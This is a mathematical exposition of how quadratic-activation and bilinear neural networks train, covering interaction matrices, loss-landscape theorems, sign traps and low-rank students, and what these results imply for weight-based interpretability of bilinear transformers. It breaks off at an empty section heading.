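# Optimization and learning theory of quadratic-activation neural networks, and what it says about bilinear transformers

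## Quadratic networks, bilinear layers and the matrix behind them

A quadratic network is a neural network with one hidden layer, in which each unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs. Its output is a weighted sum of those squares. Theorists study these networks because squaring is only mildly nonlinear, and because a single symmetric matrix describes the whole network, so training it amounts to estimating that matrix. Under stated assumptions, they can predict what training will find and how large the test error will be, which nobody can do for most nonlinear networks.

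Transformer language models alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. In a bilinear transformer, the MLPs multiply pairs of weighted sums instead of applying an activation function, which is close to squaring. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that such MLPs are much easier to analyse than ordinary ones. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, aimed to use the weights of trained models to determine directly what they compute. Does exact theory for quadratic networks support any conclusion about transformers built from similar parts?

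### From squares to a matrix

Take a network with d inputs, collected in a vector x, and m hidden units. Unit k has a weight vector wₖ and an output weight aₖ, and the network computes

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)² + … + aₘ(wₘ·x)².

The number m is the width. To reach the matrix, write the dot product wₖ·x as wₖᵀx, where ᵀ turns a column into a row. A number equals its own transpose, so wₖᵀx = xᵀwₖ, and

(wₖ·x)² = (xᵀwₖ)(wₖᵀx) = xᵀ(wₖwₖᵀ)x.

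Here wₖwₖᵀ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th weight of the unit times the j-th. Adding up the units gives

f(x) = xᵀSx, with S = Σₖ aₖwₖwₖᵀ.

S is symmetric, and its entries set how strongly each product xᵢxⱼ counts towards the output. Hence the name interaction matrix.

For example, let d = m = 2, with w₁ = (1, 2), a₁ = 1, w₂ = (0, 1) and a₂ = −3. Then f(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂)² − 3x₂² = x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂². The first unit contributes a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the second subtracts 3 from the lower right entry, so S has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). On the input (2, 1), the units give 4² − 3 = 13, and xᵀSx gives 4 + 8 + 1 = 13.

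An eigenvector of S is a direction that S only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A symmetric d × d matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ. If the eigenvectors have unit length, the function is a weighted sum of squares with no cross terms, f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)². In the example, the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and f(x) = 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)².

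That last formula is itself a quadratic network with two hidden units. It computes the same function as the network above, but with different weights. So quadratic networks are not identifiable, meaning that the function does not determine the weights, even up to harmless rescaling and reordering. In general, m linearly independent units belong to a family of equivalent weight settings with m(m−1)/2 dimensions (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025, *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*). With cubes or higher powers instead of squares, the function usually does determine the weights, up to the same rescaling and reordering, as long as the network is not too wide. An analyst can therefore hope to recover S from a quadratic network, but not the role of any single hidden unit.

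The rank of a symmetric matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. Each wₖwₖᵀ has rank one, because all its columns are multiples of wₖ, so S, a weighted sum of m such matrices, has rank at most m. Conversely, the eigenvector formula turns any S of rank r into a network with r units. A network with m ≥ d units can therefore represent every symmetric d × d matrix, provided its output weights can take either sign. If every aₖ is +1, S cannot have a negative eigenvalue at any width.

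Appending a constant 1 to the input adds linear and constant terms, which is how Pearce and colleagues handle biases. The network still cannot represent a cubic target, however wide it is.

### Convex in the matrix, not in the weights

Training means choosing weights that make a loss small. The squared loss is the average of (y − xᵀSx)² over training examples with input x and label y. Since xᵀSx is a sum of the products xᵢxⱼ, each multiplied by an entry of S, the prediction is linear in S, and fitting S is ordinary linear regression on those products. The loss is therefore convex in S, so any local minimum is a global one. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) frames the same problem as matrix sensing, the recovery of an unknown matrix from linear measurements, where each input x supplies the measurement matrix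 xxᵀ. The unknown matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, about half a million for d = 1,000, which is why theorists compare the number of examples with d² rather than with d.

But training adjusts the weights, which appear squared in S. Suppose the only example has input 1 and label 1, and the network has one hidden unit with a = 1, so S = w². As a function of S, the loss is (1 − S)², a parabola. As a function of w, it is (1 − w²)², which has minima at w = 1 and w = −1 and a local maximum at w = 0.

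Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves all the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeats. It stops wherever the gradient is zero. For the weights of unit k, the gradient is 2aₖGwₖ, where G is the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of S. If G is zero, the convex problem is solved. But the gradient can also be zero when G is not, for instance at wₖ = 0, and gradient descent may stop there without solving the convex problem.

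The one-example problem already contains most of the varieties:

- Give the network two units with output weights fixed at +1 and −1. The loss is (1 − w₁² + w₂²)², and at w₁ = w₂ = 0 it falls along w₁ and rises along w₂. This is a saddle point, a point with zero gradient that is neither a minimum nor a maximum. The downward curvature along w₁ means that a small nudge is enough to get away.
- Go back to one unit and let training change a as well, so that the loss is (1 − aw²)². At a = −1, w = 0 the loss is 1, and no small change lowers it, because aw² cannot become positive while a stays near −1. Elsewhere the loss reaches zero. This is a bad local minimum, and Arjevani and colleagues construct the same kind of point in networks of any width.
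- In the same problem, a = w = 0 is a degenerate saddle. Lower points lie right next to it, but every second derivative is zero there, so no direction curves downward and gradient descent is slow to leave.

The bad local minimum in this example can be escaped without increasing the loss. With w held at 0, a can move from −1 to +1 without changing the loss, and w can then grow until the loss is zero. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, therefore study spurious valleys, which are regions from which no path of non-increasing loss leads to a global minimum. As the example shows, a landscape without spurious valleys can still have bad local minima. Arjevani and colleagues point out that a landscape can also have a spurious valley but no bad local minimum, because the loss in the valley can keep decreasing as the parameters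 go to infinity. In practice, the absence of spurious valleys does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent follows the local slope, which is zero at a = −1, w = 0.

Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. If every output weight is +1, the squared hidden weights sum to the trace of S (the sum of its diagonal entries), so penalizing them is also exactly equivalent to penalizing the trace in the matrix problem.

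Much of the theory uses the teacher–student setting, in which a known network, the teacher, labels the inputs and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. The student's error on an input depends on the two networks only through Δ = S − S*, the student's matrix minus the teacher's. For standard Gaussian inputs, the average squared error is 2‖Δ‖²_F + (tr Δ)², where ‖Δ‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of Δ, so test error measures how far apart the two matrices are. The setting is convenient but artificial, since nobody expects text to come from a quadratic teacher with Gaussian inputs.

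### Bilinear layers

Many current language models use gated linear units in their MLPs. Such a unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same input after passing one of them through an activation function; in the popular SwiGLU version that function is called Swish. Without the activation, what remains is the bilinear layer

D(Lx ⊙ Rx),

where L and R are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and D maps the hidden units to the outputs. Noam Shazeer tried it in transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Sharkey summarizes the outcome, for models of roughly 120 million parameters, as at least level with standard MLPs per parameter and slightly behind SwiGLU.

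Hidden unit k computes a product uv, with u = lₖ·x and v = rₖ·x, where lₖ and rₖ are the k-th rows of L and R. The identity uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4 turns this into

(lₖ·x)(rₖ·x) = ¼((lₖ + rₖ)·x)² − ¼((lₖ − rₖ)·x)².

One bilinear hidden unit is thus two squared units with output weights +¼ and −¼, and a squared unit is a bilinear unit with lₖ = rₖ. The two-input example above can be written as a single bilinear unit, approximately (x₁ + 3.73x₂)(x₁ + 0.27x₂). The identity is classical, and people once used it to multiply numbers with tables of quarter-squares. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, 2026) uses it and a close relative to rewrite a standard transformer block, replacing every product of two input-dependent quantities with squares without changing what the block computes. Multiplications by fixed weights stay as they are.

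The equivalence also holds during training under plain gradient descent. Replacing lₖ and rₖ with (lₖ + rₖ)/√2 and (lₖ − rₖ)/√2 preserves all lengths and angles in weight space, so it changes neither the descent steps nor the weight-decay penalty. Training a bilinear unit is therefore the same problem as training a pair of squared units that share one output weight with opposite signs. Optimizers that rescale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam, break this equivalence, and language models are usually trained with them.

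The matrix of a single bilinear unit is lₖrₖᵀ, which in general is not symmetric. Pearce and colleagues split any such matrix M into a symmetric part ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(M − Mᵀ). Since xᵀAx equals its transpose xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, it is zero, so only the symmetric part affects the output. For example, if lₖ = (1, 0) and rₖ = (0, 1), the original matrix has a single 1 in its upper right entry, the symmetric part has ½ in both off-diagonal entries, and both matrices give x₁x₂.

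With several outputs there is one interaction matrix for each. Output i equals xᵀSᵢx, where

Sᵢ = Σₖ Dᵢₖ · ½(lₖrₖᵀ + rₖlₖᵀ).

The matrices Sᵢ together form a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this tensor has about 134 million entries. The matrices share the same hidden units, so training cannot set them independently. Tensors also lack some of the convenient properties of symmetric matrices.

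### The claim that weights are readable

Sharkey's case rests on features, which are directions in a network's activations that represent something recognizable. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of features dᵢ with strengths cᵢ. The output of a bilinear layer is then a sum over pairs of features, where each pair contributes cᵢcⱼ times a fixed vector determined by the weights. An analyst can study each pair separately and add up the results. In an MLP with an ordinary activation function, the effect of one feature depends on all the others at once, and Sharkey sees no way to break the output into such a sum.

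The note also writes a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP as an explicit sum of paths from input to output. Because the transformer's attention uses the standard softmax, the coefficients on those paths are non-polynomial functions of the input. Usage of the term "bilinear Transformer" varies, and *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) reserves it for models whose attention has no softmax. Sharkey hoped that the learning dynamics of bilinear models could also be analyzed mathematically, as those of deep linear networks had been. The note reports no experiments and describes whether its approach to features works as "ultimately an empirical question".

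Pearce and colleagues ran experiments on small image classifiers and language models. They pick an output direction, form its interaction matrix and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the input patterns that matter. They conclude that weight-based interpretability "is viable, even for large language models". They also concede that the method still depends on data in deep models, because the output directions come from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks fitted to activations on a dataset. An eigenvector is also not guaranteed to represent a single concept.

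The algebra behind these proposals is exact, but it also holds for a layer with random weights, whose eigenvectors are meaningless. Reading the weights is useful if training produces matrices with a few large eigenvalues that reflect the task. Whether training does this depends on optimization and statistics, and the theory of quadratic networks offers three relevant properties.

A landscape is benign if it has no bad local minima or spurious valleys and every saddle has a direction of downward curvature. The matrix an analyst reads then does not depend on where training got stuck. In *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017) proved that all local minima are global and all saddles have such a direction for networks of width at least 2d with suitably mixed, fixed output weights. When the low-rank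 solution is known, theory gives the spectrum of the learned matrix in advance and explains why few eigenvalues are large. Generalization is predictable when a formula gives the test error for a given number of examples, and therefore how closely S matches the matrix that generated the data. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) derive both the spectrum and the error for wide networks with weight decay and Gaussian inputs.

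These theorems concern one layer with one output. A language model has many layers, each with hundreds or thousands of outputs, and attention between them. Any of these additions could break one of the properties without affecting the others.

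## Wide networks with one output and their loss landscape

Since the loss is convex in S, and a wide network with free output weights can represent every S, training can miss the global minimum only because of how the weights encode S. Several theorems give conditions that rule this out. They look similar, but some apply to fixed output weights and others to trained ones, and their definitions of a good landscape vary.

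### The escape argument

As before, G is the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of S, and the gradient for the hidden weights of unit k is 2aₖGwₖ. At a critical point, where every gradient is zero, Gwₖ = 0 for each unit with a nonzero output weight. If those weight vectors span all d input directions, G must be zero, and S solves the convex problem. Training can therefore get stuck only where those vectors don't span the input space. Arjevani and colleagues show that S then has rank below d, so a critical point with a full-rank S is always a global minimum. Checking the rank of S is thus a quick test for a trained network, but it is inconclusive when S has low rank. Analysts would most like to find low-rank matrices, and for those they have to compute G.

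Now suppose one unit is idle, meaning its hidden weights are zero but its output weight a is not. Moving its weight vector from 0 to εu, where u has length 1 and ε is small, adds aε²uuᵀ to S. The loss changes by aε²uᵀGu, plus terms of order ε⁴. If a is positive and uᵀGu is negative for some direction u, the loss falls. So at a local minimum with an idle unit whose a is positive, uᵀGu ≥ 0 for every u. If a is negative, the same argument gives uᵀGu ≤ 0. At a local minimum with idle units of both signs, uᵀGu = 0 for every u, so G = 0 because G is symmetric.

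Trained networks rarely contain units that are exactly idle, but Soltanolkotabi and colleagues show that linearly dependent weight vectors have the same effect. Suppose Σₖ cₖaₖwₖ = 0 for some coefficients cₖ, not all zero, where k runs over the positive units. Shifting each wₖ by εcₖu then changes S by exactly ε²(Σₖ aₖcₖ²)uuᵀ, because the terms of order ε cancel. Moving an idle positive unit would change S in the same way. For example, if two units with output weight 1 and weight vector (1, 0) move to (1, ε) and (1, −ε), the lower right entry of S grows by 2ε² and the other entries stay the same.

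The theorem of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues follows quickly. It assumes squared loss, a width of at least 2d, and fixed output weights, with at least d positive and at least d negative. If the weight vectors of the positive units span all d dimensions, G = 0 at every critical point. Otherwise, these d or more vectors lie in a space of fewer than d dimensions, so they are linearly dependent and can act as a spare positive unit. The same argument applies to the negative units. In every case, a critical point without downward curvature is a global minimum. The theorem holds for any number of examples, with any inputs and labels.

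Because the loss falls in proportion to ε², each such saddle has a direction of downward curvature, and gradient descent from a random start almost never settles there. However, the theorem sets no lower limit on the size of that curvature, so it doesn't bound the training time. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove a bound in a narrower setting, where the teacher's output weights all have one sign, the student has more than d units with equal output weights of that sign, the inputs are Gaussian, and the number of examples is between roughly d log d and d². In this setting, every point with a small gradient and little downward curvature has a small loss, and known variants of gradient descent find such points in polynomial time.

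Bilinear units meet the sign condition automatically, because each one is equivalent to two squared units with output weights of opposite sign. A one-output bilinear layer with at least d hidden units and fixed, nonzero output weights therefore contains at least d squared units of each sign. Its loss has no bad local minima, and every saddle has a direction of downward curvature. These properties do not depend on the optimizer, but they do not guarantee that a given optimizer will reach the minimum.

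### Widths, signs and losses

Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, fix every output weight at +1. S then has no negative eigenvalue, and the global minimum is the best fit among such matrices, which can be a poor fit if matching the labels requires negative eigenvalues. With this restriction, the argument requires only a spare positive unit. Let ⟨G, S⟩ denote the sum of the products of matching entries. By convexity, the loss at any other matrix S′ is at least the loss at S plus ⟨G, S′⟩ − ⟨G, S⟩. Here ⟨G, S⟩ = 0 because Gwₖ = 0 for every unit, and ⟨G, S′⟩ ≥ 0 for every S′ with no negative eigenvalue because uᵀGu ≥ 0 for every u. So no permitted matrix has a lower loss than S, and width d is enough. The loss can be any convex, twice differentiable function of the prediction. Du and Lee also allow weight decay, which adds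 a multiple of the identity to G without changing the argument.

The main result requires a width of only about √(2n), where n is the number of examples. The proof counts dimensions. Suppose the width m is below the number of inputs d, and m(m+1)/2 is greater than n. If the m weight vectors were independent at a critical point, the derivative matrix would send an m-dimensional space to zero, which imposes m(m+1)/2 conditions on a symmetric matrix. With the penalties included, that matrix is a fixed part plus a combination of the n matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, so it has only n adjustable coefficients, which is normally too few to meet the conditions. The weight vectors are then dependent, and the network has a spare unit. For 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, 141 units are enough instead of 1,000.

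The word "normally" is needed because there are exceptional cases, which Du and Lee rule out with probability one by adding a tiny random penalty to the loss. Their guarantee therefore applies to the perturbed loss, not the original, but they can make both the perturbation and the resulting gap between the two minima as small as they like.

Venturi and colleagues train the output weights together with the hidden ones. For squared loss, one output and a width of at least 2d + 1, they construct a path from any starting point to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. The path first rearranges the weights, without changing S, until d units have the eigenvectors of S as their hidden weights and the rest have output weight zero. The hidden weights of d of these remaining units can then be set to the eigenvectors of an optimal matrix T without changing the loss. Next, the old output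 weights shrink to zero while the new ones grow, so that S moves in a straight line to T. The loss is convex in S, so it never rises along this line. The construction needs 2d units to represent S and T at once, and the extra unit guarantees that more than d units have output weights of the same sign, which the rearrangement requires. Venturi and colleagues expected that a more involved proof would reduce the required width to d.

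Arjevani and colleagues give that proof, which covers any smooth convex function of S, not only squared loss. At width d the network has too few neurons to represent a second matrix alongside S, so the weights have to change continuously with S. This is possible as long as the eigenvalues of S stay distinct, because the eigenvectors then change continuously. Repeated eigenvalues are rare enough to avoid. For example, a symmetric matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, r) has a repeated eigenvalue only if p = r and q = 0. These matrices form a line in the three-dimensional space of (p, q, r), and another line chosen at random will miss it. When an eigenvalue of S passes through zero, an output weight has to change sign, so the proof would not work with fixed output weights.

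| Theorem | Width | Output weights | Loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | at least 2d | fixed, at least d positive and d negative | squared | no bad local minima, downward curvature at every saddle |
| Du and Lee | at least d | fixed at +1 | convex and twice differentiable, with weight decay | same, among matrices without negative eigenvalues |
| Du and Lee, small width | below d, with m(m+1)/2 > n | fixed at +1 | as above, plus a tiny random penalty | same, with probability one, for the perturbed loss |
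| Venturi and colleagues | at least 2d + 1 | trained | squared | no spurious valleys |
| Arjevani and colleagues | at least d | trained | any smooth convex function of S | no spurious valleys |

These theorems hold for any data. With trained output weights, d is also the smallest width that works for every loss and dataset, because Arjevani and colleagues show that at any smaller width some convex loss produces bad minima and spurious valleys. For squared loss and any width up to d − 1, Venturi and colleagues had already constructed data distributions that produce arbitrarily bad valleys, so the data distribution matters for narrow networks.

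ReLU, softplus and sigmoid networks have no such threshold. Venturi and colleagues prove that, with at least two inputs, for every width there is a data distribution that produces arbitrarily bad valleys. This is an advantage of squaring, but these distributions are worst cases. For a class of activations that includes ReLU, they also show that a path of non-increasing loss usually leads from a random start to within roughly 1/m of the best possible error, if the target function is regular enough. On a finite training set, a network with any continuous activation has no bad valleys once its width reaches the number of examples.

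### The sign trap

Suppose the target is the 2 × 2 identity matrix I and the loss is the squared Frobenius distance, the sum of the squared entries of S − I. If every output weight is −1 and every hidden weight is zero, then S = 0 and the loss is 2. Moving one unit's weight vector to εu, where u is a unit vector, makes S = −ε²uuᵀ and raises the loss to (1 + ε²)² + 1. More generally, any sufficiently small change to the hidden and output weights leaves the output weights negative, so S has no positive eigenvalue. Both eigenvalues of I − S are then at least 1, and the loss is at least 2. The point is therefore a bad local minimum, however many negative units the network has.

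Changing one output weight to +1 and moving that unit to εu gives a loss of (1 − ε²)² + 1, which falls from 2 to 1 as ε grows from 0 to 1. The loss can't fall further because one positive unit can supply only one positive eigenvalue. A second positive unit brings it to zero. In general, Arjevani and colleagues prove that S cannot have more positive eigenvalues than the network has positive output weights, and the same holds for negative ones. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues therefore need d units of each sign rather than a single spare of each.

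Whether the starting point is a trap depends on which weights are trained. If the output weights are fixed at −1, no choice of hidden weights gives a loss below 2, so the point is a global minimum. The sign-reversed version of Du and Lee's theorem applies to this network, but it guarantees only the best fit possible with negative output weights.

If training also changes the output weights, then, as in the one-unit example in the previous section, the point is a bad local minimum but does not lie in a spurious valley. The output weights can move from −1 to +1 at a constant loss of 2, and from there the loss can fall to zero. A theorem that rules out spurious valleys therefore rules out strict bad minima, which have lower loss than every nearby point, but not flat ones like this.

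One could still hope that training never ends up in such places, since the exact trap is a thin set of weight settings. Arjevani and colleagues show that this hope fails for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow,

daₖ/dt = −wₖᵀGwₖ and dwₖ/dt = −2aₖGwₖ.

Multiplying the first equation by 2aₖ gives the rate of change of aₖ², and taking the dot product of the second with wₖ gives the rate of change of ½‖wₖ‖². Both rates equal −2aₖwₖᵀGwₖ, so aₖ² − ½‖wₖ‖² stays constant during training. If this difference is positive initially, aₖ can never reach zero and so never changes sign. If every unit starts with aₖ < 0 and aₖ² > ½‖wₖ‖², S never has a positive eigenvalue, and the flow either diverges or converges to a minimum that is not global. These starting points are defined by strict inequalities, so they fill a region of positive volume at every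 width.

Arjevani and colleagues add that random starts of this kind become less likely as the network gets wider, because all the output weights would have to share the wrong sign. This is true, but the cap on eigenvalues can also cause failure when only some of the output weights are negative. Suppose the target is the d × d identity and the output weights have random signs that cannot change. The flow can reach the target only if at least d units have positive output weights. The probability of this is 2⁻ᵈ at width d and slightly more than one half at width 2d. For the 2 × 2 identity, the chance of failure is at least 75 percent with two units and at least about 1 percent with ten.

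How much this matters depends on the scale of the starting weights. A common choice gives each hidden weight vector a length of about 1 and each output weight a size of about 1/√m. In a wide network, aₖ² is then well below ½‖wₖ‖², and the output weights can change sign. The same conservation law keeps wₖ away from zero, so no unit can settle at the trap described above. Bad minima with nonzero hidden weights are still possible. For example, if the target has eigenvalues 1 and −1, two negative units that together fit the −1 are stuck. Ordinary gradient descent also takes finite steps, so it obeys the conservation law only approximately.

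### Ways around the trap

Fixing the output weights, with at least d positive and d negative, removes the bad minima. Whenever the weight vectors fail to span the input space, spare units of both signs are available, so training cannot get stuck with an eigenvalue of either sign missing. This requires twice the width and leaves the output weights untrained.

In *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*, Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020) prove that quadratic networks have bad local minima, and that these are easy to escape when the width is at least d and the model also uses the norm of each input as a regressor. Arjevani and colleagues credit them with an earlier example of the sign trap. A short calculation shows why the regressor helps. Adding a trainable term c‖x‖² to the output adds cI to the interaction matrix, so the derivative of the loss with respect to c is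 the trace of G, which is zero at a critical point. A spare negative unit ensures that G has no positive eigenvalue, so G must be the zero matrix. With the regressor, a spare unit of one sign is therefore enough. In the 2 × 2 example, c grows from 0 to 1.

Bilinear units avoid the trap even when training changes their output weights. An idle bilinear unit can move to lₖ = εu and rₖ = εv, which changes the loss by approximately Dₖε²uᵀGv. Replacing v with −v reverses the sign, so a unit with nonzero Dₖ can lower the loss whenever G is not zero. If Dₖ = 0, changing lₖ and rₖ does not affect the loss, so they can move slightly to make lₖᵀGrₖ nonzero, and a small change in Dₖ can then lower the loss. A one-output bilinear layer with at least d hidden units therefore has no bad local minima for any smooth convex loss in S. It does have degenerate saddles, such as the point where every weight is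 zero.

For networks with one output, the loss landscape is a reason to prefer bilinear units to plain squared ones. The width condition is easy to meet, since the hidden layer of a transformer MLP is usually several times wider than its input.

The condition that the loss depend on S alone is easier to violate. Weight decay on both layers violates it and creates a new bad minimum at the origin. Take a single squared unit with the loss (1 − aw²)² + λ(a² + w²). The loss is 1 at a = w = 0. Near that point, the penalty is quadratic in the weights while the reduction in fitting error is only cubic, so every nearby point has a higher loss. Yet the loss at a = w = 1 is 2λ, which is lower for any λ below ½. Because the minimum at the origin is strict, it also lies in a spurious valley. Bilinear units have the same problem because their output is also cubic in the weights. When λ is small, training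 would fall back to zero only from a small region, and practitioners do not start there. Still, none of the theorems with trained output weights covers training with weight decay. Du and Lee's theorem does allow weight decay, because it fixes the output weights.

### Fitting the training data and beyond

Reaching a global minimum of the training loss can be a weak achievement, because a wide enough network can do it even with random labels. For squared loss, G is proportional to Σᵢ eᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is the error on example i. For almost every choice of up to d(d+1)/2 examples, the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ are linearly independent, so every error must be zero when G = 0. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues point out that this does not depend on the labels. With d = 20, a wide enough network fits any labels on up to 210 generic examples.

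Their experiments suggest that training often succeeds at much smaller widths than the theorems require. With 20 inputs, 100 Gaussian examples and labels from a quadratic teacher, they ran gradient descent from several random starts for each teacher and counted a success only if every run reached a global minimum. The fitted success rate passed one half at a width of 5.5, where the network has about 110 hidden weights for its 100 examples, whereas the theorem for fixed output weights requires a width of 40. Reaching a global minimum from a few starts does not prove that there are no bad minima, but it suggests that they were not much of an obstacle to training.

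These minima are not unique, which is the more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to interpret S. With fewer than d(d+1)/2 examples, infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly. For 1,000 inputs and 100,000 examples, they form a flat family with at least 400,500 dimensions. A benign landscape ensures that training can reach one of these matrices, but which one depends on the starting weights, the optimizer and the penalty.

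Du and Lee use weight decay to say something about new data. Their bound assumes a Lipschitz loss, meaning that changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. For Gaussian inputs and n of at least d log d, they state that with high probability

test loss − training loss ≤ C · M² · √(d/n),

where M² bounds the sum of the squared hidden weights and C absorbs the Lipschitz constant and another constant that they do not specify. The printed proof gives an additional factor of √(log d), which a sharper bound on random matrices would remove. For inputs of length at most b, √(d/n) becomes b²√(log d/n).

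The bound depends on the size of S, as measured by its trace, and not on the network's width. The trace is again the sum of squared hidden weights, and for a matrix without negative eigenvalues it is also the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The bound does not assume that a quadratic teacher produced the labels. However, it excludes the plain squared loss, which is not Lipschitz, and it cannot predict an actual test error because its constant is unspecified.

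The bound indicates how many examples are needed. Suppose that a teacher has r units with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and that the student's weights have the same total size, so that M² = r. For Gaussian inputs, the teacher's output has a standard deviation of √(2r), and dividing the bound by this gives C√(rd/(2n)). The number of examples needed is therefore proportional to d for a teacher with a few units, and to d² for a teacher whose width grows in proportion to d.

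## Narrow networks and non-Gaussian data

A student with m units has an interaction matrix of rank at most m, so if m is smaller than the number of inputs, the student cannot reproduce a teacher whose matrix S* has full rank. Training can at best find the matrix of rank at most m that is closest to S*. Training a narrow network is therefore a form of low-rank approximation in which the input distribution determines which matrix is closest.

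Convexity in S rules out bad minima for wide networks, but not when the rank of S is limited. The average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two, so the line between two matrices that the student can represent usually passes through matrices that it can't. At a critical point, the equations Gwₖ = 0 still imply GS = 0, but G can be nonzero if S has rank below d.

### What a narrow student converges to

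If the loss is the squared Frobenius distance ‖S − S*‖²_F, then G = 2(S − S*), and GS = 0 means that S and S* act identically on the column space of S. The student therefore has some of the teacher's eigenvectors, with the same eigenvalues, and omits the rest. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the loss is lowest when the student includes the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values. Arjevani and colleagues also describe the other choices. If S* has d distinct, nonzero eigenvalues, each set of m eigenvectors gives one critical point of rank m. This point is a local minimum among rank-m matrices exactly when no omitted eigenvalue has the same sign as an included one and a larger absolute value.

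If all the teacher's eigenvalues are positive, only the best approximation passes this test, but others can pass when the signs are mixed. For example, if the teacher has eigenvalues 3 and −2 and the student has one unit, keeping the 3 leaves a loss of 4 and keeping the −2 leaves a loss of 9. Both are local minima, because any path between them passes through S = 0, where the loss is 13. The worse one lies in a spurious valley, which a network of width two would not have.

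No distribution of inputs produces exactly the Frobenius loss. To find the loss for actual data, let Δ = S − S* as before, and let the inputs be independent with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment κ = E[xᵢ⁴], called the kurtosis. The average squared error is

E[(xᵀΔx)²] = Σ ΔᵢⱼΔₖₗ E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ],

where the sum runs over all four indices. The expectation is zero whenever some index occurs only once, which leaves these terms:

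- all four indices equal, which contributes κ ΣᵢΔᵢᵢ²;
- i = j and k = l, with i ≠ k, which contributes (tr Δ)² − ΣᵢΔᵢᵢ²;
- i = k and j = l, or i = l and j = k, with i ≠ j, which contributes 2‖Δ‖²_F − 2ΣᵢΔᵢᵢ².

Together they give

2‖Δ‖²_F + (tr Δ)² + (κ − 3) ΣᵢΔᵢᵢ²,

a formula that Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, derived for inputs of any variance. Gaussian inputs have κ = 3, which removes the last term and leaves the Gaussian loss stated earlier, 2‖Δ‖²_F + (tr Δ)².

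For this Gaussian loss, Arjevani and colleagues prove a variant of the Eckart–Young theorem. The student again keeps m of the teacher's eigenvectors, but it adds the same number c to each kept eigenvalue, where c is the sum of the dropped eigenvalues divided by m + 2. The test for a local minimum is the same as before, except that we first add c to all the eigenvalues, both kept and dropped.

For example, let the teacher have eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 and the student one unit, so that S = s·vvᵀ with v of length 1. Write q for vᵀS*v, which lies between 1 and 3. Then ‖Δ‖²_F = s² − 2qs + 14 and tr Δ = s − 6, and the loss is

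2(s² − 2qs + 14) + (s − 6)² = 3s² − (4q + 12)s + 64.

For a given direction, the best s is (2q + 6)/3, which leaves a loss of 64 − (4/3)(q + 3)². This loss falls as q rises, so the best direction is the teacher's first eigenvector, where q = 3, s = 4 and the loss is 16. Minimizing the Frobenius loss instead gives s = 3, which has a Gaussian loss of 19.

The second eigenvector, with s = 10/3 and a loss of 30.7, is a saddle point because turning v towards the first eigenvector raises q and turning it towards the third lowers q. The third eigenvector, with s = 8/3 and a loss of 42.7, is also a saddle point because turning v in any direction lowers the loss, while changing s raises it.

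The eigenvalue is 4 rather than 3 because the student also has to match the teacher's average output, which is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A trainable constant added to the output would supply the missing average, and the best eigenvalue would return to 3. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) builds a similar correction into the activation by subtracting each unit's average output. Without a correction, an analyst reading this student's matrix would find the right direction but overstate its strength by a third.

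With mixed signs, training can also end with the wrong directions. Arjevani and colleagues trained a three-unit student 1,000 times on 50,000 Gaussian examples from a teacher with eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5. Their theorem gives 25 nonzero critical points of rank one to three, six of which are minima among matrices of the same rank. The trained students ended close to the predicted minima, but reached only four of the six. The signs of the output weights explain why. At the other two, a spare unit of either sign could still lower the loss, and each of the remaining four belongs to one combination of signs. Their formula gives the following values:

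| Output weights after training | Eigenvalues of the student | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| two positive, one negative | −4.2, 2.8, 4.8 | 10.4 |
| one positive, two negative | −3.2, −1.2, 5.8 | 26.4 |
| three positive | 1.75, 3.75 | 54.5 |
| three negative | −1.67 | 110.7 |

Only the first row is the global minimum. In the second, the student has the teacher's −2 but not its 3. The theory accurately predicts the possible outcomes, but which one an analyst finds depends on the starting weights.

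### How the data change the landscape

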